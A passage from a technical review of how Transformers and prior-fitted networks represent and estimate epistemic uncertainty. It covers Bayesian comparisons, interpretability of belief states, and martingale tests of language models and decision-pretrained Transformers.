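Several earlier papers, including the one by Müller and colleagues that introduced prior-fitted networks, proposed a method that takes less computation. It samples one next reward for each action and takes the action with the highest sample. This resembles Thompson sampling, except that each sample includes the noise of a single outcome. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 0.5 on average, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Even an agent that knows this exactly will draw a negative sample for the better action 31% of the time and then choose the worse one. Its loss stays at about 0.15 per round on average, so its total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Mittal and colleagues prove that such cases exist. Cai and colleagues observed the same linear growth in simulation, and they report that the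 earlier papers had tested the method on problems with almost no noise in the rewards.

Averaging many samples does not solve the problem if each is an independent draw of the next outcome, with none added to the context. The average then converges to the predicted mean, so the agent always takes the action that currently looks best and never explores on purpose. In the simulations, this also did poorly in the long run. The imagined outcomes have to influence one another, because the model's uncertainty about the action appears in that dependence.

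### Looking back at earlier predictions

Generating data is awkward when each outcome comes with an input. To extend a table of patients, for example, a model would have to generate new patients' test results as well as their outcomes, but prior-fitted networks learn to predict only the outcomes. Fortini and colleagues avoid generation by examining how the model's predictions change as it processes the real data.

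Let g_k be the predicted probability after k observations and Δ_k = g_k − g_(k−1) the change caused by the kth. They calculate

V_n = (1/n) × the sum of k²Δ_k² for k from 1 to n

and estimate the epistemic variance as V_n/n. For a coin with a uniform prior, the change after flip k is exactly (y_k − g_(k−1))/(k + 2), where y_k is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Multiplying by k roughly undoes the division and recovers how far the outcome was from the prediction. The average square of those errors estimates the noise in one flip, α(1 − α), and dividing by n gives the usual variance of an average over n flips. If 100 flips alternate between heads and tails, the formula gives about 0.0022, against an exact value of 0.0024.

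A predictive central limit theorem justifies this approach. Under certain conditions, the posterior over the probability that the predictions converge to is approximately normal, with mean g_n and variance V_n/n. Among other things, changes in the predictions must shrink at a suitable rate, and any systematic drift must cancel out over time, which is a weaker requirement than the martingale property. In a small Transformer trained on coin flips, the approximation closely matched the exact posterior after 200 flips. Computing the approximation requires one run of the network per observation and no access to the weights.

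Fortini and colleagues then applied the formula to TabPFN, a widely used prior-fitted network for tabular data. They tested it on three artificial data sources with ten input variables and known probabilities. The 95% bands contained the true probability at individual test points 87% to 97% of the time with 200 examples, and 98% to 100% of the time with 1,000. Bands meant to contain the true probabilities at all test points at once did so only 48% to 88% of the time with 200 examples, but at least 96% of the time with 1,000. Bands from the bootstrap, which reruns TabPFN on resampled data, contained the true probability at individual points 85% to 92% of the time with 1,000 examples.

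These results support using the method for cautious estimates on larger datasets. Each figure comes from only 50 simulated datasets, and a 95% band that always contains the truth is probably too wide. Fortini and colleagues could not check the theorem's conditions on TabPFN itself, and they assumed the rate at which its predictions settle.

A more serious problem arises far from the data, where TabPFN predicts that every class is about equally likely and hardly changes that prediction as examples arrive elsewhere. The formula treats a stable prediction as a well-informed one, so it gives low epistemic uncertainty in regions with no examples. Fortini and colleagues suggest that this could be useful in searches that ought to stay near known examples, such as searches for stable molecules, but it is wrong for a system that should detect unfamiliar inputs.

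### Training on pairs of answers

Every method so far relies on several outcomes from the same source, such as flips of one coin or clicks on one article. Many datasets have only one outcome per input, like one label for each image or one reply to each question. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow et al., 2024) proposes collecting two outcomes for each input.

One method trains a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. The model predicts the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. Someone who already knows how often experts give each answer can't predict the second any better after seeing the first, but a student who is guessing can. So if seeing the first answer changes the model's prediction of the second, the model lacked some knowledge of how experts respond.

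To measure the gap for an answer y, let p be the model's probability for y and p′ its probability for y as the second answer when the first was also y. As with the coin, the estimated variance of the true probability around p is p(p′ − p). This formula works because a model gives the same prediction for all questions it cannot tell apart, although the true probability q of y may differ among them. Two independent answers to one such question are both y with probability q². If the model's probabilities for pairs are calibrated, p × p′ is the average of q² over these questions, and subtracting p² leaves the variance of q.

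Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse, that a model that correctly reports both the average and the spread of the true probabilities is equivalent to one calibrated on pairs. The method therefore detects ignorance from any cause, including too little training or too small a network, and not just uncertainty about a hidden task. It also detects errors that all members of an ensemble share.

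They tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of small images that more than 50 people each labelled. Some images are ambiguous even to people, so a good method should distinguish those from images the network has failed to learn. A harder version added classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with the actual error, summed over classes:

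| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Training on pairs (better of two networks) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder version, and its estimate didn't move.

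The method also works on text. Johnson and colleagues trained a Transformer with 19 million parameters to make true statements about digits of π, such as "That's an even number". The wording varied at random, so a low probability could reflect either ignorance of the digit or the many ways to phrase a fact. They measured confidence with the ratio p/p′, which cancels out the effect of phrasing. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, the ratio was 0.25 for one statement that the digit is six and 0.53 for a statement that it is even. They also prove that for a calibrated model, the average of 1 − p/p′ is an upper limit on how often the model gives answers that the experts never would. The limit usually held in the experiment. Malformed samples occasionally produced ratios above 1, and rarely above 10,000, which would be impossible if the model were calibrated.

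A third experiment used the recorded actions of expert players who crossed a frozen lake and always avoided an unsafe patch. The model was shown the patch only half the time, and simple imitation would have led it to cross at random when the patch was hidden. But the model had been trained on pairs of expert routes with the patch in the same place, so one route across the lake would have changed its prediction of another. A filter based on p/p′ rejected those routes and kept the ones around the lake.

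Suitable training data is hard to find because most text on the internet doesn't come with a second independent reply to the same prompt. However, Johnson and colleagues expect that collecting pairs of replies for fine-tuning could be practical.

### Why one label per example is not enough

Evidential deep learning, the weakest method in the table above, is meant to separate ignorance from noise without repeated outcomes. The network outputs a distribution over possible probabilities rather than a single probability. For a coin, a narrow peak around α = 0.5 would represent confidence that the coin is fair, and a flat curve would represent ignorance of its bias. However, training uses one observed label per example, and a single label doesn't show how wide the curve should be.

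*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examines the usual training objective, which draws a probability from the curve, scores it against the label and averages over draws. With log loss or squared error, predicting the curve's mean scores at least as well on average as drawing from the curve. Training therefore narrows the curve to a spike. After seven heads in ten flips, the loss is lowest when the curve puts all its weight on α = 0.7, and the curve would be just as narrow after a single flip.

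Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for departing from a flat curve, with a weight λ that they choose, so the width of the curve depends on λ. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and one that lands heads 5% of the time, and measured the entropy of the optimal curve on a scale from 0 bits for a spike to about 10 for a flat line. After 100,000 flips, a λ of 0.5 gave 2.7 bits for both coins, and a λ of 0.1 gave about 1.6 for both. Exact Bayesian inference from a uniform prior gives roughly 2.7 bits for the fair coin and 1.5 for the other. The larger λ is therefore about right only for the fair coin and the smaller only for the biased one, and a developer would have to know the correct entropy already to choose between them.

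Other objectives have the same problem. Some evidential methods score only the mean of the curve, and according to *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), their optimum is not unique. As in the coin example, a spike at 1/2 and a flat curve have the same mean. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to regression and counts and concludes that the resulting measures are only relative. They might rank some inputs as more uncertain than others, but their values have no fixed meaning. A follow-up to the 2022 paper, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), finds that no loss on single labels seems to reward honest reports of epistemic uncertainty the way log loss rewards honest probabilities.

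*Decoupling Is Not Identification* (Wang, 2026) shows the same failure in next-token prediction. Wang trained small Transformers to predict the next character of *Moby-Dick* from the previous eight. Each network also output a "concentration", meant to measure how much evidence supported its prediction. Wang compared this with the number of times each eight-character string occurred in the training text. After standard evidential training, the correlation between concentration and count was 0.001 when Wang controlled for the confidence of the prediction.

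Wang then trained the concentration directly on the counts, withholding the counts of 20% of the strings. The correlation on those strings rose to 0.201. When given one string that occurred in training and one that never did, the concentration also ranked them correctly 77% of the time. The entropy of an ordinary network's predictions did so 49% of the time, no better than chance. The experiment used one novel and a very small model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

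Even the trained concentration predicted mistakes poorly. When Wang ranked predictions by certainty to see which ones a cautious system should decline to make, plain entropy did far better. About 56% of the errors came after strings that the network had seen in training. Many familiar strings in a novel have several plausible next letters, so a network can have plenty of evidence and still guess wrong.

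## How closely do Transformers match exact Bayesian predictions, and how do they compute them?

The log-loss argument describes an ideal predictor, so only experiments can show how close a trained Transformer comes to it. Small Transformers match the exact Bayesian answer very closely on several artificial tasks where it is known. On a harder task, their errors are largest when the context is consistent with many tasks, which is when epistemic uncertainty is greatest.

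### Hidden pairings and hidden states

Agarwal and colleagues call such tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one of them, each sequence has its own random one-to-one pairing, or bijection, between V = 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The sequence reveals one pair at a time, and the network has to predict the output for each new input. Every unused output is equally likely, so at position k the correct prediction is spread evenly over V − k + 1 outputs and has an entropy of log₂(V − k + 1):

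| Position k | Outputs still possible | Correct entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 4.32 |
| 2 | 19 | 4.25 |
| 11 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 17 | 4 | 2 |
| 19 | 2 | 1 |

The pairing involves no noise, so all of this uncertainty is epistemic. On 2,000 new pairings, the entropy of predictions from a six-layer Transformer with 2.67 million parameters differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits. A network could get the entropy right by spreading its prediction over the right number of wrong outputs, so Agarwal and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the exact prediction, which was about 0.0008 nats.

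There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, far too many for the network to memorise. It doesn't need to weigh each one, because ruling out the outputs already used gives the exact answer.

Another task uses a hidden Markov model (HMM), a system that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The current state determines the probabilities of the next state and the symbol. To track the state, an observer first uses the transition probabilities to predict the new state from the old belief, then multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that it would emit the symbol just seen. Agarwal and colleagues generated a new HMM with five states and five symbols for every sequence and put the HMM's probabilities at the start of the input. On sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training, a nine-layer Transformer had an average entropy error of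 0.000075 bits.

Some details of this result are unclear. The paper reports an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018 (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event). These figures cannot both be right, because by Pinsker's inequality a KL divergence that small limits the total variation distance to about 0.007. Either figure would still mean a close match. The paper also describes the training target as the next symbol in one passage and as the hidden state in another. If it was the hidden state, training revealed that state to the network, which ordinary next-token prediction never does.

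The regression task adds a continuous unknown. The network receives six noisy outputs of a random linear function of three inputs and predicts a seventh. A four-layer Transformer with 857,000 parameters came within 0.034 nats of the exact predictive distribution, a much larger error than on the other two tasks.

### Other architectures and longer sequences

Agarwal and colleagues ran the same tests on three other designs. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) has neither attention nor memory and receives the whole context as one long input. An LSTM is an older recurrent network with a memory. Mamba also has a memory, but updates it in a way that depends more flexibly on the input. They also added a recall task, in which the network sees 16 cues with their targets and must then give the target for a repeated cue.

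| Architecture | Bijection error (bits) | HMM error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | At chance |

The LSTM tracked which outputs had appeared but did not learn to update a belief about a changing state. Mamba updated such beliefs better than the Transformer, but on the recall task it needed two and a half times as much training and was still less accurate. On regression, the MLP's KL divergence was 0.22 nats, about six times the Transformer's. Agarwal and colleagues note that these results describe what each design achieved under standard training, not the limits of what it could do.

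The Transformer in this comparison had an HMM error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the best Transformer, though the two had almost the same number of parameters. The near-exact match therefore depends heavily on how a network is set up, not just on whether it is a Transformer.

Accuracy also depends on sequence length. The best HMM network's average error rose from 0.000075 bits at 20 symbols, the training length, to 0.0125 at 30 and 0.029 at 50. The error at 50 is still small, but it is nearly 400 times the error at 20. Agarwal and colleagues note that the error grows smoothly, with no jump after position 20, and take this as evidence that the network learned a general updating rule rather than a calculation specific to 20 steps.

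They also trained a version without attention in its top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols but 1.79 bits at 50. For comparison, the maximum entropy over five outcomes is 2.32 bits. Two networks can therefore match Bayesian predictions almost equally well at the training length and still behave very differently on longer sequences.

### When the process itself is unknown

In the HMM task, the network receives the HMM's probabilities in its input, so only the current state is uncertain. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (Gagnon, Elmoznino et al., 2025) tests networks without giving them these probabilities. Its benchmark, MetaHMM, contains 12,288 HMMs assembled from shared parts, each with 20 hidden states and 50 symbols. Every sequence comes from one of these HMMs, and the network has to infer which one from the symbols alone. This is much closer to a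 language model's situation, since a language model usually has no explicit description of the process behind a text.

Gagnon and colleagues trained four sizes of Transformer, from 1.1 million to 25 million parameters, and tested them on HMMs not used in training. At every position, they compared each network's predictions with those of an exact Bayesian predictor, using the average of the KL divergences in both directions. The networks matched the Bayesian predictor on the first few symbols, then did clearly worse, then improved again as the context narrowed down the possible HMMs.

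They suggest that the first predictions are easy because a network can memorise how often each symbol follows each very short opening. With 50 symbols, there are up to 2,500 openings of length two and 125,000 of length three, so memorising soon stops working. The network must then infer the process while many candidates still fit the data.

The bump in the error was smaller in larger networks but was still there at 25 million parameters. Training on sequences of random length, which puts more weight on short contexts, produced no significant improvement.

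Gagnon and colleagues then split prediction into two steps. A separate network sampled several guesses about the process from the context, and the Transformer made a prediction for each guess. Averaging these predictions to get the final one approximates the integral that defines the posterior predictive distribution. This method brought the smallest Transformer closer to the exact answer in short contexts, and more samples helped further, but for the largest Transformer it was worse than the ordinary prediction. They think engineering problems may be partly responsible, so it remains unclear whether the bump comes from too little computation per prediction.

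The amount of information that the correct prediction depends on is a more likely explanation for the two studies' different results than the number of hypotheses, which is vastly larger in the bijection task than in MetaHMM. For the bijection task, this information is a list of used outputs, and for an HMM with known probabilities, it is a belief over five states. In MetaHMM, an exact predictor has to consider 12,288 HMMs with 20 states each, or 245,760 combinations, which have no obvious short summary. Training data is a less likely explanation, because the MetaHMM networks processed about 12.8 million sequences, twice as many as Agarwal and colleagues' HMM network.

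Large language models can also learn an unfamiliar HMM from a prompt. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, on long strings of symbols from 75 HMMs, without extra training. In most cases, the models' predictions approached the best possible ones as the string grew towards 4,096 symbols. But those best predictions were calculated using the HMM's true probabilities, which no learner could know at the start. The experiment therefore shows that the models learn the process, but not whether they express the right amount of uncertainty while learning it.

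### Fitting curves

Gaussian process regression allows a similar test with continuous data. A Gaussian process is a prior over curves, specified by a function κ(x, x′) that gives the covariance between the curve's heights at x and x′. Given noisy observations, the exact prediction at a new point is a normal distribution with known formulas for its mean and variance.

Müller and colleagues trained a prior-fitted network on data from such a prior. The network divides the range of possible outcomes into bins and outputs a probability for each. Its means and intervals looked so close to the exact ones that Müller and colleagues added arrows to the plot to mark the differences. This comparison was visual, covered only a few examples, and did not measure how often the intervals contained the truth. The numerical evidence is the log loss, which came very close to the optimum on datasets of up to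 2,000 examples and got closer with more training.

Another test used a prior in which properties such as the smoothness of the curves are unknown, so no exact formula for the predictions exists. In that test, the network had a lower log loss than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than either.

Kang and colleagues work out how attention could perform the calculation. The exact formula requires solving a system of linear equations with one equation per observation. Their hand-built Transformer does so by repeated correction, using a method called Richardson iteration. For values v₁, v₂, … at points x₁, x₂, …, each layer updates an estimate u at every point x:

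new u(x) = (1 − ησ²) u(x) + η × the sum over i of κ(xᵢ, x) (vᵢ − u(xᵢ))

Here σ² is the noise variance and η is a step size. Attention computes the sum by moving each remaining error vᵢ − u(xᵢ) to x, weighted by the covariance κ(xᵢ, x), so nearby observations count for more. If the vᵢ are the observed outcomes, u converges to the predictive mean. At the same time, the layers run the same calculation with κ(xᵢ, x) in place of the outcomes, which converges to the amount by which the data reduce the variance.

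Suppose there is a single observation of 1, at the very point where we want a prediction. Let the prior variance and the noise variance both be 1, and the step size 0.25:

| Layers completed | Mean | Predictive variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 1.625 |
| 3 | 0.4375 | 1.5625 |
| Exact answer | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The remaining error halves with each layer, an example of the exponential convergence that Kang and colleagues prove. The exact variance is 1.5, of which 1 comes from noise and 0.5 from uncertainty about the curve. A network with too few layers would therefore overstate its epistemic uncertainty in this example.

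The construction also explains why a network might fail on larger datasets than it saw in training. More observations require a smaller step size, so a network that learned its step size on smaller datasets can overshoot further with every layer. Kang and colleagues trained networks with a structure similar to their construction on datasets of 64 to 128 examples. The error rose sharply outside that range without normalised attention weights, but stayed stable from 40 to 200 examples when the weights summed to one, as in standard Transformers. Even with normalisation, convergence slows as the dataset grows. For one common choice of κ, they prove that a depth proportional to the number of examples is enough.

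The trained networks' predictions and 90% intervals improved with more layers and with a wider range of dataset sizes in training. This fits the account of attention as an iterative solver, though it doesn't prove that ordinary prior-fitted networks work this way.

Kang and colleagues also compared a prior-fitted network with a Gaussian process on house prices in Sacramento. The two methods' 5% and 95% quantiles agreed closely except in areas with no nearby observations. Predictions there depend mostly on the prior, and the two methods may have different priors, so the disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. But a user can't infer much about the network's uncertainty in those areas from close agreement near the data.

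### What attention computes in small networks

In a Transformer, each position produces a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. Attention compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier ones and brings in a weighted mix of their values. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel.

In the bijection network, Agarwal and colleagues found that the first layer's keys for different inputs are nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.052, compared with 0.082 for random vectors. This helps later layers look up each input without confusing it with others. Attention narrows progressively with depth to the keys compatible with the evidence.

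They then removed parts of the network one at a time. Removing one particular head in the first layer did far more damage than removing any other, while many later heads were partly redundant. Removing any whole layer increased the entropy error more than tenfold.

Between 100,000 and 150,000 training steps, the attention patterns barely changed, but the attention outputs spread out along a smooth curve ordered by posterior entropy. Predictions improved over the same period, mainly at late positions where few outputs were still possible. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, 2025) attributes this behavior to the way the log loss changes attention scores and values during training.

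The removals show that the network needs these components, but they are weaker evidence that each component carries out a step of Bayes' rule, because removing an essential part would disrupt almost any calculation.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of a simpler network, a one-layer Transformer. Bayesian updating is sequential, because each new belief builds on the last, whereas attention combines all the earlier tokens at once. The paper uses Mess3, a family of HMMs with three states and three symbols, to examine how the network deals with this mismatch.

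Piotrowski and colleagues found that attention starts from the prior and adds a correction for each earlier token, equal to the change in belief that the token would justify on its own. Older tokens count for less because the hidden state may have changed since. In one version of Mess3, the weight falls to 55% with each step back, so a token five steps further back gets about 5% as much weight. They derived this decay and the directions of the corrections from the HMM's probabilities, and the trained network closely matched both.

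Adding up corrections can give a different answer from Bayes' rule. With the earlier bag of fair and biased coins, one head raises the probability of a biased coin from 0.5 to 0.643, a correction of 0.143. Adding 0.143 for each of three heads gives 0.929, while Bayes' rule gives 0.854, and a fourth head would take the total above 1. In the Mess3 network, the layer after attention processes each position separately and turns the sum of corrections into something close to the correct belief.

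Some networks predict well without tracking a belief from step to step. Dai, Gao and colleagues trained a Transformer with one layer and one head on a single HMM with three states. Its attention concentrated on a few recent symbols, and its output weights almost exactly matched the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. This works because old symbols gradually become irrelevant when an HMM keeps changing state. The same method would fail for a coin of unknown bias, where the first flip is as informative as the latest. A good match with Bayesian predictions on one task therefore doesn't show which method the network uses, and that method might do much worse on a different task.

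### The shape of a belief inside the network

At each position, a Transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked in this vector for the Bayesian observer's belief about the hidden state.

For Mess3, a belief consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. A corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete ignorance. The beliefs that follow from all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a Transformer to predict the next symbol, then used linear regression to map the 64 numbers in its residual stream onto the correct beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal.

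They checked that the regression had not created the pattern itself. The pattern appeared gradually during training and was still clear when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different sequences, the pattern collapsed to a point in the centre.

The three probabilities in Mess3 are closely tied to the next-symbol prediction, so a second process better tests whether the network represents more than its output. This process repeats groups of three bits, where the first two are random and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows that a new group is about to start gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 1, and this uncertainty is pure noise. A second observer, who has just started reading, also gives it 50% but doesn't know the position in the group. Someone who knew the hidden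 state could predict that bit with certainty a third of the time, so a third of the second observer's one bit of uncertainty is epistemic.

This process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which lead to the same next-bit prediction. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations of these states closely followed distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95), and followed distances between next-bit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network's activations therefore distinguished between belief states even when they led to the same next-bit prediction.

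Shai and colleagues found the full pattern only when they combined the activations from all the layers. They explain that the final layer only has to produce the next prediction, so distinctions that matter only for later predictions can disappear before the final layer.

### Does the network use the belief?

Recovering a belief from a network's internal representation by regression shows only that the information is present. Researchers test whether the network uses it by changing the representation and checking whether the prediction changes to match the new belief, but Shai and colleagues did not run this test.

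*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) shows that decoding beliefs from a Transformer's activations can be weak evidence that it learned to compute them. Abdullah X trained two-layer Transformers on HMMs with four hidden states until their loss was within about 0.02 nats per token of the optimum. A regression on their activations recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of up to 0.925. But it recovered them about as well from an untrained Transformer with the same architecture, and at least as well from a list of the last four symbols. Even an untrained Transformer passes information about recent symbols forward, and in an HMM those symbols can largely determine the belief.

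The choice of regression matters too. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, returned to the Mess3 network from Shai and colleagues and compared ordinary least squares with ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. They then shifted the activations along the directions that each method had found and measured how far the network's output was from the correct prediction for the new belief:

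| Method | Error in decoding the belief | Error after changing the belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |

Ordinary least squares decoded the belief more than 40 times as accurately, but changing the activations along the directions it found had almost no effect on the output. Along each independent direction, the regression weight equals the covariance with the belief divided by the variance of the activations. A direction in which the activations barely vary can therefore get a very large weight from a tiny covariance. In this network, one direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the total weight. Ridge regression adds a constant to the denominator, which keeps such weights small.

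Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty's size by testing its effect on the output, so they did not find the useful directions by decoding alone. Their result still supports the idea that the Mess3 network uses a belief about the hidden state. It also shows that the network may not use the representation with the best decoding accuracy.

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a network trained on two processes that influence each other. Its activations represented the beliefs about each process in a separate subspace. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one process with the belief from a different history, the output moved about 98% of the way to the correct prediction for the new combination. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions, which suggests that the network had learned how predictions depend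 on beliefs rather than memorizing separate cases. The method did not work well on every process they tried.

The effect also depends on how informative the symbols are. X replaced the activations at one position with those from a donor sequence in either the same estimated state or a different one. With clear symbols, donors in a different state changed the prediction by an extra 0.227 in KL divergence. This difference fell to 0.072 with less informative symbols and to 0.002 when the states were hardest to tell apart. Part of this decline is probably unavoidable, because if all the states emit similar symbols, even a large change in belief should barely alter the prediction.

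Interventions on a pretrained language model have given a less clear answer. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) gave Pythia-410M up to eight words labelled as positive or negative and asked it to label another. They calculated the Bayesian answer under a simple model of the labels. One direction in the network's value vectors correlated strongly with the entropy of its predictions, and the activations moved along it as the number of examples grew. Removing that direction from a single layer disrupted the pattern there, while removing a random direction did not. But the match with the Bayesian answer did not worsen correspondingly. The researchers conclude that the model's uncertainty can be read from this direction but is also represented elsewhere in the network.

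## Do the predictions satisfy the consistency conditions of Bayesian belief?

The comparisons with exact Bayesian answers needed artificial tasks with a known prior. Nobody knows a large language model's prior, so researchers can't calculate the correct prediction for a string of coin flips in its prompt. But every Bayesian predictor of exchangeable data must meet certain conditions whatever its prior, and researchers can check these from a model's outputs alone. Trained Transformers often fail these checks, though it is less clear whether the failures are large enough to matter.

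### Two conditions that hold for every prior

A sufficient statistic summarizes the data without losing any information about the latent task variable. For a coin, the numbers of heads and tails are sufficient, so a Bayesian predictor must make the same prediction after HHT as after THH. For normally distributed rewards with a known noise level, the number of rewards and their total are sufficient, so replacing rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 with two rewards of 0.5 shouldn't change any belief about the mean. This condition is stronger than order invariance because it also applies when the rewards themselves differ.

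The martingale property concerns a model's response to its own samples. Take a coin with a uniform prior that has landed heads seven times in ten flips. The predicted chance of heads is 8/12, or 0.667. Now add one imagined flip, drawn from that prediction:

| Imagined flip | Probability | Next prediction for heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 0.667 | 9/13 = 0.692 |
| Tails | 0.333 | 8/13 = 0.615 |
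| Average | | 0.667 |

The average equals the original prediction, as it must for any prior. The prediction is the posterior mean of the coin's bias, and the possible posteriors after the next flip average to the current posterior. An imagined flip adds no new evidence, so it can't change the prediction on average.

Suppose a model always overstates the chance of heads by 0.01. This adds only about 0.0003 bits of log loss per flip, but the model's samples contain slightly too many heads, which raises its later predictions. One sampled flip raises the average prediction by only 0.0008, but a hundred raise it by 0.022 and a thousand by 0.044. The drift slows but never stops, so the share of heads in a long continuation doesn't settle at a value drawn from the posterior.

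*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a case where this would matter. A company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial. It has a language model simulate the other 50 many times and uses the average result to decide whether to continue. If the simulated patients shift the estimate on average, the model has created apparent evidence without any new data, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

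Exchangeability implies the martingale property, so a model that clearly violates this property is not doing Bayesian inference on exchangeable data. Satisfying the property does not prove that a model is doing such inference, because some predictors that are not exchangeable also satisfy it.

### Early language models

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which are now several generations old. They used three kinds of artificial data:

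- coin flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads
- normally distributed numbers with a mean of −1, 0 or 1 and a variance of 1
- short patient records, in which a disease had a 30% chance without fever and a 70% chance with it

According to the prompts, the observations were independent and came from the same distribution. In the coin and number experiments, each model received 20, 50 or 100 observations and generated 200 continuations, either half as long as the observed data or twice as long.

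One test statistic measured drift by subtracting the average of the second half of a continuation from the average of the first half. Another compared how strongly an outcome was related to the next outcome and to one several steps later. In a Bayesian continuation, these two relationships are equally strong because outcomes are related only through the hidden parameter. Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure on an exact Bayesian model and checked whether the language models' statistics fell within its 95% intervals.

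On coin flips, most models passed with short continuations, although GPT-4 often failed. Models failed more often when the continuations were twice as long as the data. When Llama 2 and Mistral were tested with continuations ten times as long, the share of heads kept rising. Falck and colleagues had expected some errors in long continuations, since a small chance of going wrong at each step adds up. If that chance were 1%, a continuation of 100 flips would go wrong 63% of the time.

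However, the agreement on short continuations is weak evidence. With 200 continuations of 25 fair flips each, chance alone can move the drift statistic by almost 0.03 in either direction, so the test would often miss a real drift of one or two percentage points. Longer continuations give drift more time to build up, but they also make the test more sensitive.

The models did worse in the other two experiments. With 100 numbers of mean −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property. GPT-3.5 instead generated numbers with too little variance (0.71). The noise alone has a variance of 1, and uncertainty about the mean can only add to that, so no Bayesian model with the correct noise level would produce such numbers. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated on the patient records.

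Falck and colleagues also tested how uncertainty changed with more data. They estimated the coin's bias from each continuation and measured the width of the range containing the middle half of the estimates. For a Bayesian model, four times as much data should roughly halve this width. The widths for the larger GPT-3 and Mistral shrank at close to that rate, while those for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident with little data.

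GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worst overall. They were the only models in the study with instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests), and Falck and colleagues suggest that this made them less Bayesian. The comparison can't establish that, because the models differed in other ways too.

### Agents that choose between slot machines

Language models were not trained specifically on coin flips, so their failures could come from unfamiliar data. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, ruled out this explanation by testing Decision-Pretrained Transformers (DPTs), small models trained for the task in question. A DPT learns to predict the best action from recorded interactions. In theory, a perfectly trained DPT performs Thompson sampling, so its action probabilities should satisfy both conditions.

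The experiments used three types of bandit problem. In Gaussian bandits, the reward for each of five actions is that action's average plus normally distributed noise. In Bernoulli bandits, each of five actions either gives a reward or doesn't. In linear bandits, the rewards of ten actions depend on two shared hidden numbers, so trying one action also gives information about the others.

To test the first condition, Chen and colleagues changed each context without changing its sufficient statistic. They sorted the recorded action-reward pairs from lowest to highest reward, or replaced each action's rewards with different ones that had the same total. Bernoulli rewards can only be 0 or 1, so for those they used only sorting. Each test used 5,000 randomly drawn environments and compared the average action probabilities before and after the change.

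The martingale test requires a model that generates rewards as well as actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants, DPT' and GDPT. For each test, they sampled 5,000 continuations from a fixed starting context. They rejected a condition if the p-value was below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one if the condition held exactly.

| Model | What it learns to predict | Sufficient-statistic tests failed | Martingale tests failed |
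| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPT | The best action | 56 of 56 | Not applicable |
| DPT' | The best action and its reward | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | The next action and reward in recorded Thompson sampling | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

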